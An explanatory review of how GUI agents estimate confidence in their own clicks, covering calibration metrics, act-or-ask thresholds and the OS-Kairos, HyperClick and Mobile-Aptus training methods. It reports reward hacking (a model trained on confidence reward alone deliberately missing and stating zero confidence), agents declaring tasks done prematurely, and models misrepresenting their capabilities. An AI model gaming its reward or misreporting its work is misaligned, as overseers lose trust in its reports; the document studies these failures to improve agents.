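# How well vision-language GUI agents judge the chance that their own actions are correct

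## What it means for a GUI agent to be confident in an action

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface (GUI), meaning its windows, buttons and menus. It looks at screenshots and responds with clicks, typing and scrolling. It is built around a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Older automation tools such as Selenium and AppleScript followed scripts written by a programmer, and Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, point out that those scripts handled changed layouts and ambiguous goals poorly. A vision-language model can interpret a screen it has not seen before, so a user can just tell the agent to fill in a form or tidy a calendar.

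GUI agents sometimes click the wrong thing. An agent's confidence in an action is its estimate, made before acting, of how likely the action is to be correct. An agent that could make this estimate could go ahead with the actions that are probably correct and check with its user about the rest. Judging how good the estimate is requires defining both a correct action and a good estimate.

### The loop and the click

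GUI agents run in a short loop. In *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of desktop, phone and web tasks, the agent receives the user's instruction and the current observation, which in the main experiments is only a screenshot, and outputs one action. A controller checks that the action is valid and executes it, the screen changes, and the loop repeats. Agents usually also carry a history. The agent in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) picks its next action from a single state that condenses the instruction, the past steps and the current screen. The available actions are mostly ordinary ones such as clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting. Two special actions, DONE and FAIL, end the run, which researchers call an episode.

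Many early GUI agents read the code behind the page, where a button appears as a named element, instead of working from screenshots. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks: the code is long, most of it is irrelevant to the task, and on some platforms the agent cannot access it. Screenshots are available on every platform, but they contain only pixels, so the agent has to work out for itself where things are.

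Grounding means turning an instruction such as "open the filter menu" into a screen position. In grounding tests, a click is correct if it lands inside a rectangle that the test's makers drew around the target beforehand. All hits count equally, and so do all misses, whether they land two pixels outside a small icon or on the far side of the screen. Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that general-purpose models still struggled to hit specific elements in crowded interfaces. Models have since become much better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test built on professional software, against 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

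A click either lands inside the target's box or it doesn't, so single clicks are convenient for studying confidence. Correctness is harder to judge for a step within a longer task. Two menus may lead to the same dialog, and a scorer that compares the agent's step with the one a person once took will mark a good alternative as wrong. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only the final state of the machine, so their scores don't show which individual clicks were right.

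### What the agents can do in late 2026

The usual benchmark has been OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), people completed 72.36% of them in the original evaluation and the best model 12.24%, but by July 2026 frontier agents exceeded 85% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking, had the top system at 90.2% on 7 August. The harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* separates the share of tasks an agent completes in full from a partial score for the checkpoints it passes. The best early configuration completed 20.6% in full. On an August 2026 release of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7% in full and 77.9% in part, according to Vellum, a software company that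 reproduced the table from Anthropic's launch. The task files changed between those two results, so it is unclear how much of the gap is progress. In OS-Omni, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 68.5% across platforms, against 77.3% for people. Frontier models score higher than people on Linux, but the best agent is 33.5 points behind them on iOS and 25.6 points behind on macOS.

These agents get most steps right but still fail a large share of long tasks. An occasional error in a long run of correct actions is hard for a human supervisor to catch, and this is where a reliable warning from the agent would help most.

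### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence in an action is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the action is correct. Stated confidence is the number the model writes itself, such as "85%" beside a click. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, or small pieces of text, that spell out the action. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average these probabilities for robots, and they mention the minimum, maximum and geometric mean as alternatives. Interpreting a confidence score requires knowing which event it refers to, since theirs represents the chance that the robot's whole attempt succeeds rather than the chance that one movement is correct.

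A confidence estimate can be good in calibration, discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate. Zollo and Zemel write perfect calibration as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so 80% of the actions with a confidence of 80% should be correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks correct actions above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

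Suppose two agents make 100 clicks each, and each gets 60 right. The flat agent gives every click a 90% chance of being correct. The sorting agent gives 98% to 60 of its clicks, of which 54 are correct, and 78% to the other 40, of which only 6 are correct. Both agents have an average confidence of 90% and are overconfident at every level they report. But only the sorting agent's confidence helps someone find the 40 wrong clicks, because 34 of them are among the clicks it rated at 78%.

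The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One orders the predictions by confidence, cuts them into groups, and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. The flat agent has one group, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The sorting agent's ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.98| + 0.4 × |0.15 − 0.78|, which is also 0.30, so ECE does not distinguish the two agents. If the flat agent put 60% on every click, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would still not indicate which clicks were wrong. Grouping also hides some miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same group cancel out.

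The Brier score averages the squared distance between each confidence cᵢ and its outcome yᵢ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong):

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The flat agent scores 0.33 and the sorting agent 0.27, so ranking does improve the score here. Zollo and Zemel note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises it on average by reporting the true probabilities. But because it combines calibration and ranking in one number, a middling score does not show which of them is lacking.

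AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5. The flat agent ties on every pair, so it scores 0.5. The sorting agent has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, of which it ranks 1,836 correctly and ties on 528, so its AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC the same, so it does not reflect the fact that all of the sorting agent's confidences are too high.

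Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to fix. Given past actions with known outcomes, one can fit a curve that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy. Platt scaling, which Zollo and Zemel use, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Such a curve would change the sorting agent's 98% to 90% and its 78% to 15%, lowering its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.105 while leaving its AUROC unchanged. The same method would change the flat agent's 90% to 60% but lower its Brier score only to 0.24. These results assume that future actions resemble the ones used to fit the curve.

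### Acting above the threshold, asking below it

A confidence score is useful when it informs a decision, such as whether an agent should act or ask a human. *OS-Kairos* (2025), an agent with built-in confidence scoring, uses the simplest rule. It acts when its confidence reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise calls in a human. At the lowest threshold the agent never asks for help, and at the highest a human oversees every step.

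An agent that asks the user whenever its confidence is below a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can act when it should have asked, which is over-execution (a missed request), or ask when its action would have been right, which is over-soliciting (a needless request). Raising the threshold reduces missed requests but adds needless ones. How many it adds for each missed request it prevents depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates correct actions from incorrect ones.

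Researchers summarise the outcome with several measures. Request precision is the share of requests that the agent needed to make (papers call it intervention precision, or IP). Judgement accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent chose rightly between acting and asking; papers abbreviate it HSR. Requests per episode counts the interruptions. Step success is the share of steps that end in a correct action when a human supplies the action after each request. For the two imaginary agents, if the human always gets it right, the measures come out like this:

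| Agent and threshold | Requests in 100 steps | Wrong clicks carried out | Request precision | Judgement accuracy | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent, 90% | 0 | 40 | undefined | 60% | 60% |
| Flat agent, 95% | 100 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Sorting agent, 90% | 40 | 6 | 85% | 88% | 94% |

The middle row shows how step success can mislead. An agent that asks about everything gets a perfect score because the human does the work. Request precision can mislead in the opposite case, since an agent that asks only once, about the click it is most likely to get wrong, can score 100% while getting many other steps wrong. Judgement accuracy is harder to game, but it can make capable agents look better at judging themselves than they are. An agent that is right on 95% of steps and never asks scores 95% without assessing itself at all. The measures only make sense when read together,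 along with the agent's unaided accuracy.

Users would notice how many requests an agent makes per episode. People need 67.54 steps on average to complete an OS-Omni task. An agent that asked for help at 40% of those steps, as the sorting agent does, would interrupt its user about 27 times per task, and most users would rather do the task themselves.

### Why the number itself matters

The table leaves open where to put the threshold. Let p be the probability that the action is correct, L the cost of carrying out a wrong one, and h the cost of a question. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs h every time, if one assumes that the user's answer is right. So the agent should ask when

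(1 − p)L > h, which is the same as p < 1 − h / L.

Suppose h, the loss from asking, is 1. If a wrong action would cause a loss of 50, as a payment to the wrong account might, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 98%. If the loss would be 2, as when the agent opens the wrong menu and has to close it, the agent should ask only when its confidence is below 50%.

The sorting agent handles both situations badly when it uses its raw ratings. When L is 2, all of its ratings clear the 50% bar, so it never asks, and its 40 wrong clicks add up to a loss of 80. With corrected ratings of 90% and 15%, it would ask about the 40 doubtful clicks and get 6 of the others wrong, for a total loss of 52. When L is 50, the clicks it rates at 98% just reach the bar, so it carries them out. The 6 wrong ones add a loss of 300 to the 40 from asking about the rest. With corrected ratings, even its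 best clicks would fall short of the 98% bar, so it would ask about everything, for a loss of 100. In both situations, correcting the ratings reduces the loss without changing how the agent ranks its clicks.

For an agent that does one kind of work at one level of risk, discrimination is enough, and the ratings don't have to be true probabilities. In the low-stakes job, a developer could find by trial that any cut-off between 78% and 98% on the raw ratings brings the cost down to 52. But a general-purpose agent may go from opening a menu to confirming a payment within a few clicks, so its threshold has to change with the stakes. The formula gives the right threshold only if actions rated 90% are correct 90% of the time.

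Calibration also has limits. If the flat agent's ratings are corrected to 60%, it still acts on everything when L is 2, and its total loss is 80, compared with 52 for the sorting agent. The difference of 28 is the benefit of discrimination at that value of L.

Judgement accuracy counts a missed request and a needless one as equally bad. Under the cost rule, a missed request loses L − h, because asking would have lost h anyway, and a needless one loses h, so the two are equally bad only when L = 2h. An agent tuned for the highest judgement accuracy is therefore suited to tasks where a mistake is only twice as bad as a request, and it will ask far too seldom before payments or deletions, where mistakes do much more harm.

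In practice h varies too. It is higher when the user has walked away and the whole job has to wait for an answer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra asking questions in its coding tool Codex while it continues with work that does not depend on the reply, which lowers h. If no reply comes, the model goes ahead on sensible assumptions where it can but waits on consequential decisions. This behavior matches the cost rule, whether or not the model bases its choice on a probability.

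### Knowing one's limits more broadly

An agent's confidence in its next action is one part of its self-knowledge of capability limits, meaning how well it can tell which tasks it can do and whether it has finished the current one. Research on this ability began with text-only language models, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly.

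A GUI agent makes judgements about its own success even when it never outputs a number. Choosing DONE implies that the task is complete, and choosing FAIL implies that the agent cannot complete it. Han and colleagues found that agents routinely choose DONE too early, for instance after switching a setting without checking that the change took effect. They added a component that lists visible signs of success and has a separate model verify them before the agent may stop. When they removed this component from their system running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, success on OSWorld fell from 71.67% to 68.81%. The drop is modest, but the rest of the system stayed in place, including a mechanism for breaking out of loops.

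Laboratories have begun to measure the broader trait of truthfulness about one's own capabilities. OpenAI reports that in one evaluation GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities and the tools it had available. An agent may have this trait without well-calibrated confidence in its clicks, or the reverse. For example, it could accurately give each attempt to turn a date wheel on a phone a 20% chance of success, yet keep trying until it ran out of steps and never conclude that it should hand the job back.

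## The case for training agents to score their own actions

Developers mostly train GUI agents to click either by showing the model many screenshots with the right position marked or by letting it click and rewarding the hits. Neither method teaches the model to estimate how likely a click is to land, and researchers who favour a trained confidence score see this as the root cause of agents' poor judgement of their own clicks. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HyperClick* that models trained this way cannot tell which clicks they are able to make, and compare them to a chatbot that states false facts fluently.

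Ordinary training may even make agents worse at judging their own actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, and if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, there is no penalty for a wild guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper by MIT researchers, found that this kind of training made language models less well calibrated on question answering, and that adding a Brier score to the reward improved their calibration while maintaining accuracy.

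If the overconfidence comes from training, further training should be able to correct it. The model gives a confidence score with each action, and developers train it until the score tracks whether the action was correct. Developers need correct answers to train against, and the two main GUI systems get them from different sources. OS-Kairos uses scores from a stronger model, and HyperClick uses the bounding box around the target.

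### What untrained agents answer when asked

Zhang and colleagues ran their comparison on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose targets are small. UI-TARS, a family of open GUI agents, follows general instructions poorly, so they let it choose its click first and then asked in a second turn for its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.589 for UI-TARS-7B, 0.481 for UI-TARS-1.5 and 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. Errors this large almost certainly come from consistent overconfidence. UI-TARS-7B hit 37.6% of the targets in their rerun, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average rating was around 95%.

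The paper also reports how often a click hit its target when the model's score for that click was at or above a given cut-off. The last two rows of the table show the paper's own trained models.

| Model | All clicks | Rated 50% or more | Rated 90% or more | Rated 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3% | 29.5% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 37.6% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 39.3% |
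| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 71.2% | 78.7% |

The untrained models' ratings also do a poor job of separating correct actions from incorrect ones. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 95% improves UI-TARS-7B's hit rate by less than two points, and MiMo-VL's highly rated clicks were correct less often than its clicks overall. A correction curve fitted afterwards could bring such ratings down to the right average, but the user would then see nearly the same rating for every action.

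These 2025 models missed most of the targets, and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows as accuracy rises, even if self-assessment does not improve. A model with GPT-6 Astra's 92.7% accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every click would have an ECE of only 0.073. The large ECE figures are therefore weak evidence about current frontier agents. It would be more useful to know whether those agents give their rare misses lower confidence than their hits, which the HyperClick measurements do not show.

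The evidence that prompting fails is more mixed than advocates of training suggest. *OS-Kairos* compares its trained agent with agents that were only prompted to ask for help. The clearest failure among the prompted agents was OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, the agent later trained in the same paper. With the prompt, its task success fell from 14.29% to 9.94%, and its reported judgement accuracy was 0.00%. An accuracy of zero would mean a wrong choice at every step, which is far worse than never asking for help, so the figure more likely reflects answers with no usable score. The extra instructions reportedly disrupted the agent's ability to follow its usual ones.

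Prompting raised task success for the three other models, from 39.13% to 46.58% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 25.47% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and from 4.35% to 47.83% for GLM-4V-Plus. All three stayed far below the trained agent's 88.20%. Much of the gain presumably came from the help they received. The comparison does not include judgement accuracy for these three models, so it cannot show how well they chose when to ask for help.

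Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, ran a cleaner test outside GUI work. The text-only agent, built on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, does household tasks, plays text games and shops on a simulated site. At each step it writes down its estimate of the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Before training, the AUROC of these estimates was between 0.462 and 0.578 in the three environments, close to chance. On the shopping site, the untrained model gave a properly formatted number only 8% of the time.

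Training on outcomes raised the AUROC to between 0.681 and 0.850. Some of this reflects how far along the attempt is, which itself helps predict the outcome. After Hathidara removed what step number and output length could predict, the trained agent still scored 0.811 on the shopping site, against 0.509 for the untrained one. Training on the task without any reward for calibration left the AUROC there at 0.559. For a weak model, at least, the ability seems to come from the training rather than from asking it for a score.

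### OS-Kairos: learning a critic's marks

OS-Kairos reports a pilot on 350 difficult phone tasks. Some instructions left out information the agent needed, some led to steps it tended to get wrong, and some ran into pop-ups or missing permissions. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B chose the right kind of action 97.69% of the time but got only 59.12% of steps fully right and finished 17% of the tasks. With GPT-4o assisting at every step, it finished 62%. People generally don't want to supervise every step, so OS-Kairos aims to identify the steps where help matters.

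They collected about 1,000 instructions in English and Chinese and ran the agent on real phones. Each run went as follows:

1. GPT-4o, which acts as the critic, breaks the instruction into a list of steps, such as opening an app and tapping its search bar.
2. The agent looks at the screen and proposes an action, for example a click at a particular position.
3. The critic proposes its own action for the same screen. A text-recognition model supplies it with the names and coordinates of what is there.
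4. The critic marks the agent's action from 1 (definitely cannot achieve the goal) to 5 (definitely will). Its prompt tells it to be strict, to treat its own action as worth 5, to give at most 3 when the agent chose a different kind of action, and to deduct points for clicks that land far from its own.
5. If the mark is 5, the phone carries out the agent's action. Otherwise it carries out the critic's, and the run continues until the critic judges the task finished.

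The team checked and cleaned the recorded runs and trained on 800 of them, covering 4,078 screens. They fine-tuned the agent to write its action and the mark in one string of text. Because the mark comes last and the action stays the agent's own, the training is meant to add a mark without changing where the agent clicks. The team set the threshold for asking at 4.

On 161 test tasks, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 14.29% alone, while OS-Kairos, which can ask for help, completed 88.20%. The share of correct steps rose from 61.36% to 95.90%. *OS-Kairos* reports that the agent judged correctly whether it needed help at 86.87% of steps. It also reports that 70.75% of the agent's requests were necessary and that 96.44% of the steps it took alone needed no help. These three percentages imply that it asked for help at about 37% of steps, or roughly two requests in a typical five-step task. Of every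 100 steps, it asked for needed help at about 26, asked needlessly at 11, failed to ask for needed help at 2 and correctly went ahead alone at 61.

An agent that never asked for help would have had a judgement accuracy of about 71% on these tasks, so OS-Kairos's 86.87% is a smaller improvement than it first appears. A comparison with an agent that asks just as often but at random is more informative. Given OS-Atlas's unaided accuracy, that agent would get about 76% of steps right, while OS-Kairos got 95.90%, so its score picked out many of the steps where it needed help. It also asked needlessly about five times for each time it failed to ask when it should have. That balance might suit payments, but it would be tiresome for everyday browsing. In *Mobile-Aptus*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticise agents of this kind mainly for asking too often.

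Much of the 88.20% comes from help, because the tests on recorded tasks replace every step the agent flags with the reference action, so a request never fails. OS-Atlas reached 55.90% when fine-tuned on the same data to act alone, which is a fairer baseline than 14.29%, though that version still received no help. On the Meta-GUI benchmark, where OS-Atlas got 23.59% of steps right, task success rose from 0.42% to 87.71%, and in the paper's example OS-Kairos asks for help at nearly every step. The standard for a correct click is also looser than the box used in the grounding tests. A click counts if it falls within 14% of the screen's width of the reference point, or about 150 pixels on a phone 1,080 pixels wide.

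The team also ran 50 tasks on real phones, where no reference actions were available. OS-Atlas completed 26% of them. OS-Kairos completed 70% when a person answered its requests for help, but only 32% when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o completed 36% on its own. OS-Kairos with GPT-4o finished three more tasks than OS-Atlas, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that asks for help at the right steps can still fail if its helper is no better at those steps than it is.

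GPT-4o's limits also matter for the labels, because it judged whether each action was right but completed only 39.13% of the 161 tasks by itself. It had a plan and the recognised screen text to help during labelling, and the team cleaned the results afterwards. But judgement accuracy here still measures agreement with GPT-4o's marks. If GPT-4o wrongly marked down an action, that step counts as needing help, and OS-Kairos is scored as correct for flagging it.

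To test how much the choice of critic matters, the team switched to Qwen-VL-Max, and judgement accuracy fell to 57.63%. The size of that drop is doubtful, because judgement accuracy is a weighted average of request precision and the matching figure for steps the agent takes alone. The team reports these as 61.50% and 91.55% for this critic, so judgement accuracy cannot be below 61.50%. Some drop is plausible, since a worse critic should train the agent to score its actions less accurately.

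Raising the threshold from 0 to 5 increased step success and task success, as it must when each extra request for help brings in a correct action. Judgement accuracy stayed roughly level, which the team takes as a sign that OS-Kairos identifies hard steps at any threshold. This measure is weaker than it looks, because a step counts as needing help when the critic's mark falls below the same threshold, so raising the threshold changes both which steps need help and which steps the agent flags. The level accuracy shows that the agent's marks stay close to the critic's across the scale. It does not help a user choose a threshold, because the cost rule requires a probability and the success rate for a mark of 4 is unknown. Someone would first have to count how often actions marked 4 succeed.

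Scores are also specific to the agent whose actions were scored. A newer model may easily manage a click that OS-Atlas can't, and if it learned its scores from OS-Atlas's mistakes, it would then ask its user for help unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues likewise call confidence inherently dependent on the agent. The OS-Kairos team reused their labels for three other models, with task success between 76.40% and 85.09%, but those models learned OS-Atlas's actions along with its scores. A developer who wants a new agent to keep its own way of acting has to run the critic again on that agent's actions.

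### HyperClick: scoring a click against its box

HyperClick does without the critic. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Xiaomi, use public grounding datasets in which each target already has a box, so a program can check any click the model makes. The model outputs a position followed by a confidence to three decimal places, and its reward has three parts:

R = R_format + R_correctness + R_confidence

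The format reward is for following the template. The correctness reward is 1 if the click lands inside the box and 0 if it doesn't. The confidence reward is a Brier score turned upside down so that higher is better:

R_confidence = 1 − (ĉ − target)²

Here ĉ is the confidence the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues used a graded target for it instead of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The target is 1 at the centre of the box, falls along a Gaussian curve towards the edges, and drops to 0 everywhere outside. The curve's standard deviation in each direction is a quarter of the box's size in that direction.

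For a button 40 pixels wide, the standard deviation is 10 pixels. A click 10 pixels to the side of the centre has a target of exp(−½ × 1²), or about 0.61. A click just inside the side edge, about 20 pixels from the centre, has a target of exp(−½ × 2²), or about 0.14. Both clicks are correct and would open the same menu. Near a corner, where the click is off-centre in both directions, the target is about 0.02.

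The model is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each screenshot and instruction, the model produces a group of eight answers. The program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. To keep the changes small, GRPO caps how much a single update can benefit from shifting an answer's probability and penalises drifting too far from the original model.

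Four invented answers for the 40-pixel button show which kinds of answer earn more reward. The totals exclude the format reward because it is the same for all four.

| Answer | Target | Confidence reward | Total reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit at the centre, rated 90% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 | +0.84 |
| Hit at the side edge, rated 90% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.42 | +0.27 |
| Miss, rated 10% | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.16 |
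| Miss, rated 90% | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.96 |

Training discourages misses at both high and low confidence, but it discourages the high-confidence ones far more strongly. This difference teaches the model to lower its confidence rating when it is likely to miss.

HyperClick's ECE on ScreenSpot-Pro is 0.249, against 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model for its larger version. Part of such a drop can come from a model simply learning to give lower ratings. Hathidara found that in a live version of the text-agent experiment, much of the drop in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 came from the agent learning how often it succeeded overall. HyperClick learned more than its overall success rate, because the clicks it rates higher hit more often. Of the clicks it rated 50% or more, 61.3% hit, compared with 78.7% of those it rated 95% or more. These percentages do not show how many clicks met each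 cut-off.

HyperClick remains overconfident in its highest ratings. Ratings of 95% or more should be rare under its training target, which on the 40-pixel button stays above 0.95 only within about 3 pixels of the centre. Yet about a fifth of the clicks with such ratings missed the box.

### Why the reward needs both parts

A model rewarded only for the quality of its confidence can get the full reward by clicking somewhere obviously wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Suppose for simplicity that the target is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A real attempt with a 50% chance of success and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.75 on average, while the deliberate miss earns 1. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the confidence reward alone, the model learned this kind of trick and its accuracy fell to 2.1%, as they report in the revised version of the paper.

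Adding the correctness reward restores the incentive to try. If p is the chance of hitting, an honest attempt now earns 1 + p² on average, while a deliberate miss still earns 1. The margin is very thin for hard clicks, falling from 0.25 at a 50% chance to 0.01 at a 10% chance. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, objects to this kind of overlap, in which the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. It suggests that the overlap may make training sensitive to the mix of examples, and proposes a reward under which any correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

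The choice of the Brier score matters here too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with the logarithmic score, which also favours honest probabilities but has no limit on its penalties. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberate miss would again earn about 0.19 more than an attempt with a 50% chance of success, even with the correctness reward included.

The first version of *HyperClick*, from October 2025, reports 48.0% accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro with the confidence reward alone and 47.5% with the format reward alone, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse. A format reward gives the model no information about where to click. If those figures are right, most of the rise from Qwen2.5-VL's 26.8% came from another part of training, possibly the warm-up on correctly answered examples before reinforcement learning. The 2.1% result is much more consistent with how the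 reward is calculated.

### What the trained number means

With a plain hit-or-miss target, the best number for the model to write is the true probability of a hit. If a click has a 70% chance of landing, a rating of 70% earns an average confidence reward of 0.79, a rating of 50% earns 0.75 and a rating of 100% earns 0.70. Hathidara gives the general form. For a true probability p and a rating c, the average reward is

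1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The model controls only the last term, which vanishes when c = p.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for HyperClick's target. The best rating is now the average value of the bell curve over the places where the click might land, with misses counting as 0. If a model always hits the button but its clicks land evenly all over it, the average target is about 0.36, so the model should rate its clicks at 36% even though they never miss. In the revised paper, Zhang and colleagues correctly state that the target is not meant as an absolute probability, but a rating that isn't a probability is less useful to a user deciding when the agent should act.

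The mismatch is worst on wide elements, where people click anywhere. On a search bar 800 pixels wide, a click 300 pixels to the left of the centre works but has a target score of 0.32. If a wrong click is twice as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, so it would stop to ask about this click unnecessarily. A correction curve can raise the scores afterwards, but it can't separate a safe off-centre click from a likely miss when both are rated 32%.

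The gain from a graded target looks small in practice. In principle, it corrects a flaw in hit-or-miss feedback, which treats a click near the edge like one in the centre even though a small shift outward would have missed. In the first version's comparison on ScreenSpot-Pro, the hit-or-miss target reached 47.7% accuracy, and curves with a standard deviation of a half, a quarter and a sixth of the box reached 48.0%, 48.2% and 45.7%. With 1,581 test items, the margin of error on each figure is more than a percentage point either way, so the half-point advantage over the hit-or-miss target could easily be chance. The comparison also measures only accuracy, while the purpose of training a confidence score is to get better confidence. In Hathidara's text agents, too, having some reward for calibration mattered much more than its exact form. Six different calibration rewards gave AUROCs between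 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping margins of error.

In one of two further checks on the confidence ratings, Zhang and colleagues inserted positions they chose into the model's answer and had it continue with a confidence for each. In the examples they show, the ratings are high around the right element and close to zero elsewhere. This suggests that the rating depends on the position and not only on how hard the screen looks.

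HyperClick's other check kept the click fixed and sampled the confidence eight times with the model's randomness turned up. The average variance was about 0.02, which the paper describes as stable. But that is a standard deviation of about 0.14, enough to move a click's confidence across a threshold from one run to the next. HyperClick normally runs with the randomness off, which makes the output repeatable but doesn't make the underlying estimate more reliable.

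HyperClick is easier than OS-Kairos to adapt to a new model. A box around a button is the same for every agent, so developers can reuse the datasets and train the new model on feedback from its own hits and misses. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to MiMo-VL, and its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 39.9% to 49.5%. They still had to retrain the model, which requires access to its weights and a fair amount of computing (they used 16 high-end GPUs). The burden of retraining is the main objection in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026), which proposes estimating confidence from the probabilities of the coordinate digits in a single pass, without training or repeated sampling.

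## What preference fine-tuning does to the scores

OS-Kairos flags most of the steps where it needs help, but at about 11 steps in every 100 it asks about something it could have done alone. Wu and colleagues tried to remove these needless requests by training the agent further, and published the result as Mobile-Aptus in May 2026. The first stage repeats the OS-Kairos training. The second, called preference fine-tuning, shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. Mobile-Aptus asks for help a third less often than OS-Kairos. The published figures suggest this is mostly because the agent became readier to act, not because its scores became more accurate.

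### How direct preference optimization works

Preference fine-tuning was developed around chatbots, where people find it easier to choose the better of two replies than to write a perfect one. Developers used to train a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning to produce replies that the reward model rated highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that aims for the same result without the reward model or the reinforcement learning, by training the language model directly on the pairs of replies that people compared.

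Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₀. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₀|x) / π₀(y₀|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model has to stay to the copy. When β is larger, a smaller shift from the copy is enough to make the loss on a preference pair low.

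Suppose an agent has chosen a click and must score it from 1 to 5, as in OS-Kairos. Before DPO, it gives a score of 5 a probability of 60% and a score of 1 a probability of 10%. A training pair ranks 5 above 1. At the start, the model and the copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of 5 to 75% and lowers the probability of 1 to 2%, then with β = 1 the bracket is log 1.25 − log 0.2 = 1.83, and the loss falls to 0.15.

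Leaving the 5 at 60% and cutting the 1 to 1.6% would give the same loss. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, compared with that ratio in the copy, so DPO sets no target for either probability, unlike the Brier reward in HyperClick.

The lack of a target matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose clicks of a certain kind succeed 70% of the time, so 70% of the pairs prefer a 5 to a 1 and the other 30% prefer a 1 to a 5. The average loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of writing 5 rather than 1 by (7/3)^(1/β). That factor is 2.3 when β = 1 and about 4,800 when β = 0.1, a common setting. An agent that minimised this loss completely would write 5 practically every time, even though 30% of these clicks fail. Training normally stops well short of that point, but it moves the scores in that direction.

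### How Mobile-Aptus builds its pairs

Wu and colleagues reuse the recorded phone runs from OS-Kairos, in which GPT-4o had marked each of the agent's actions. They build the pairs as follows:

1. They run the agent on every recorded step and compare its mark with GPT-4o's. If both marks fall on the same side of the threshold for asking, they skip the step. The remaining steps are the ones where the agent would ask needlessly or fail to ask.
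2. For each of these steps, they convert the instruction and the screenshot into lists of numbers and find the k recorded steps whose lists are most similar. They discard any that fall below a minimum similarity.
3. They run the agent on each similar step. The recorded action with GPT-4o's mark becomes the preferred answer, and the agent's own action and mark become the rejected one.
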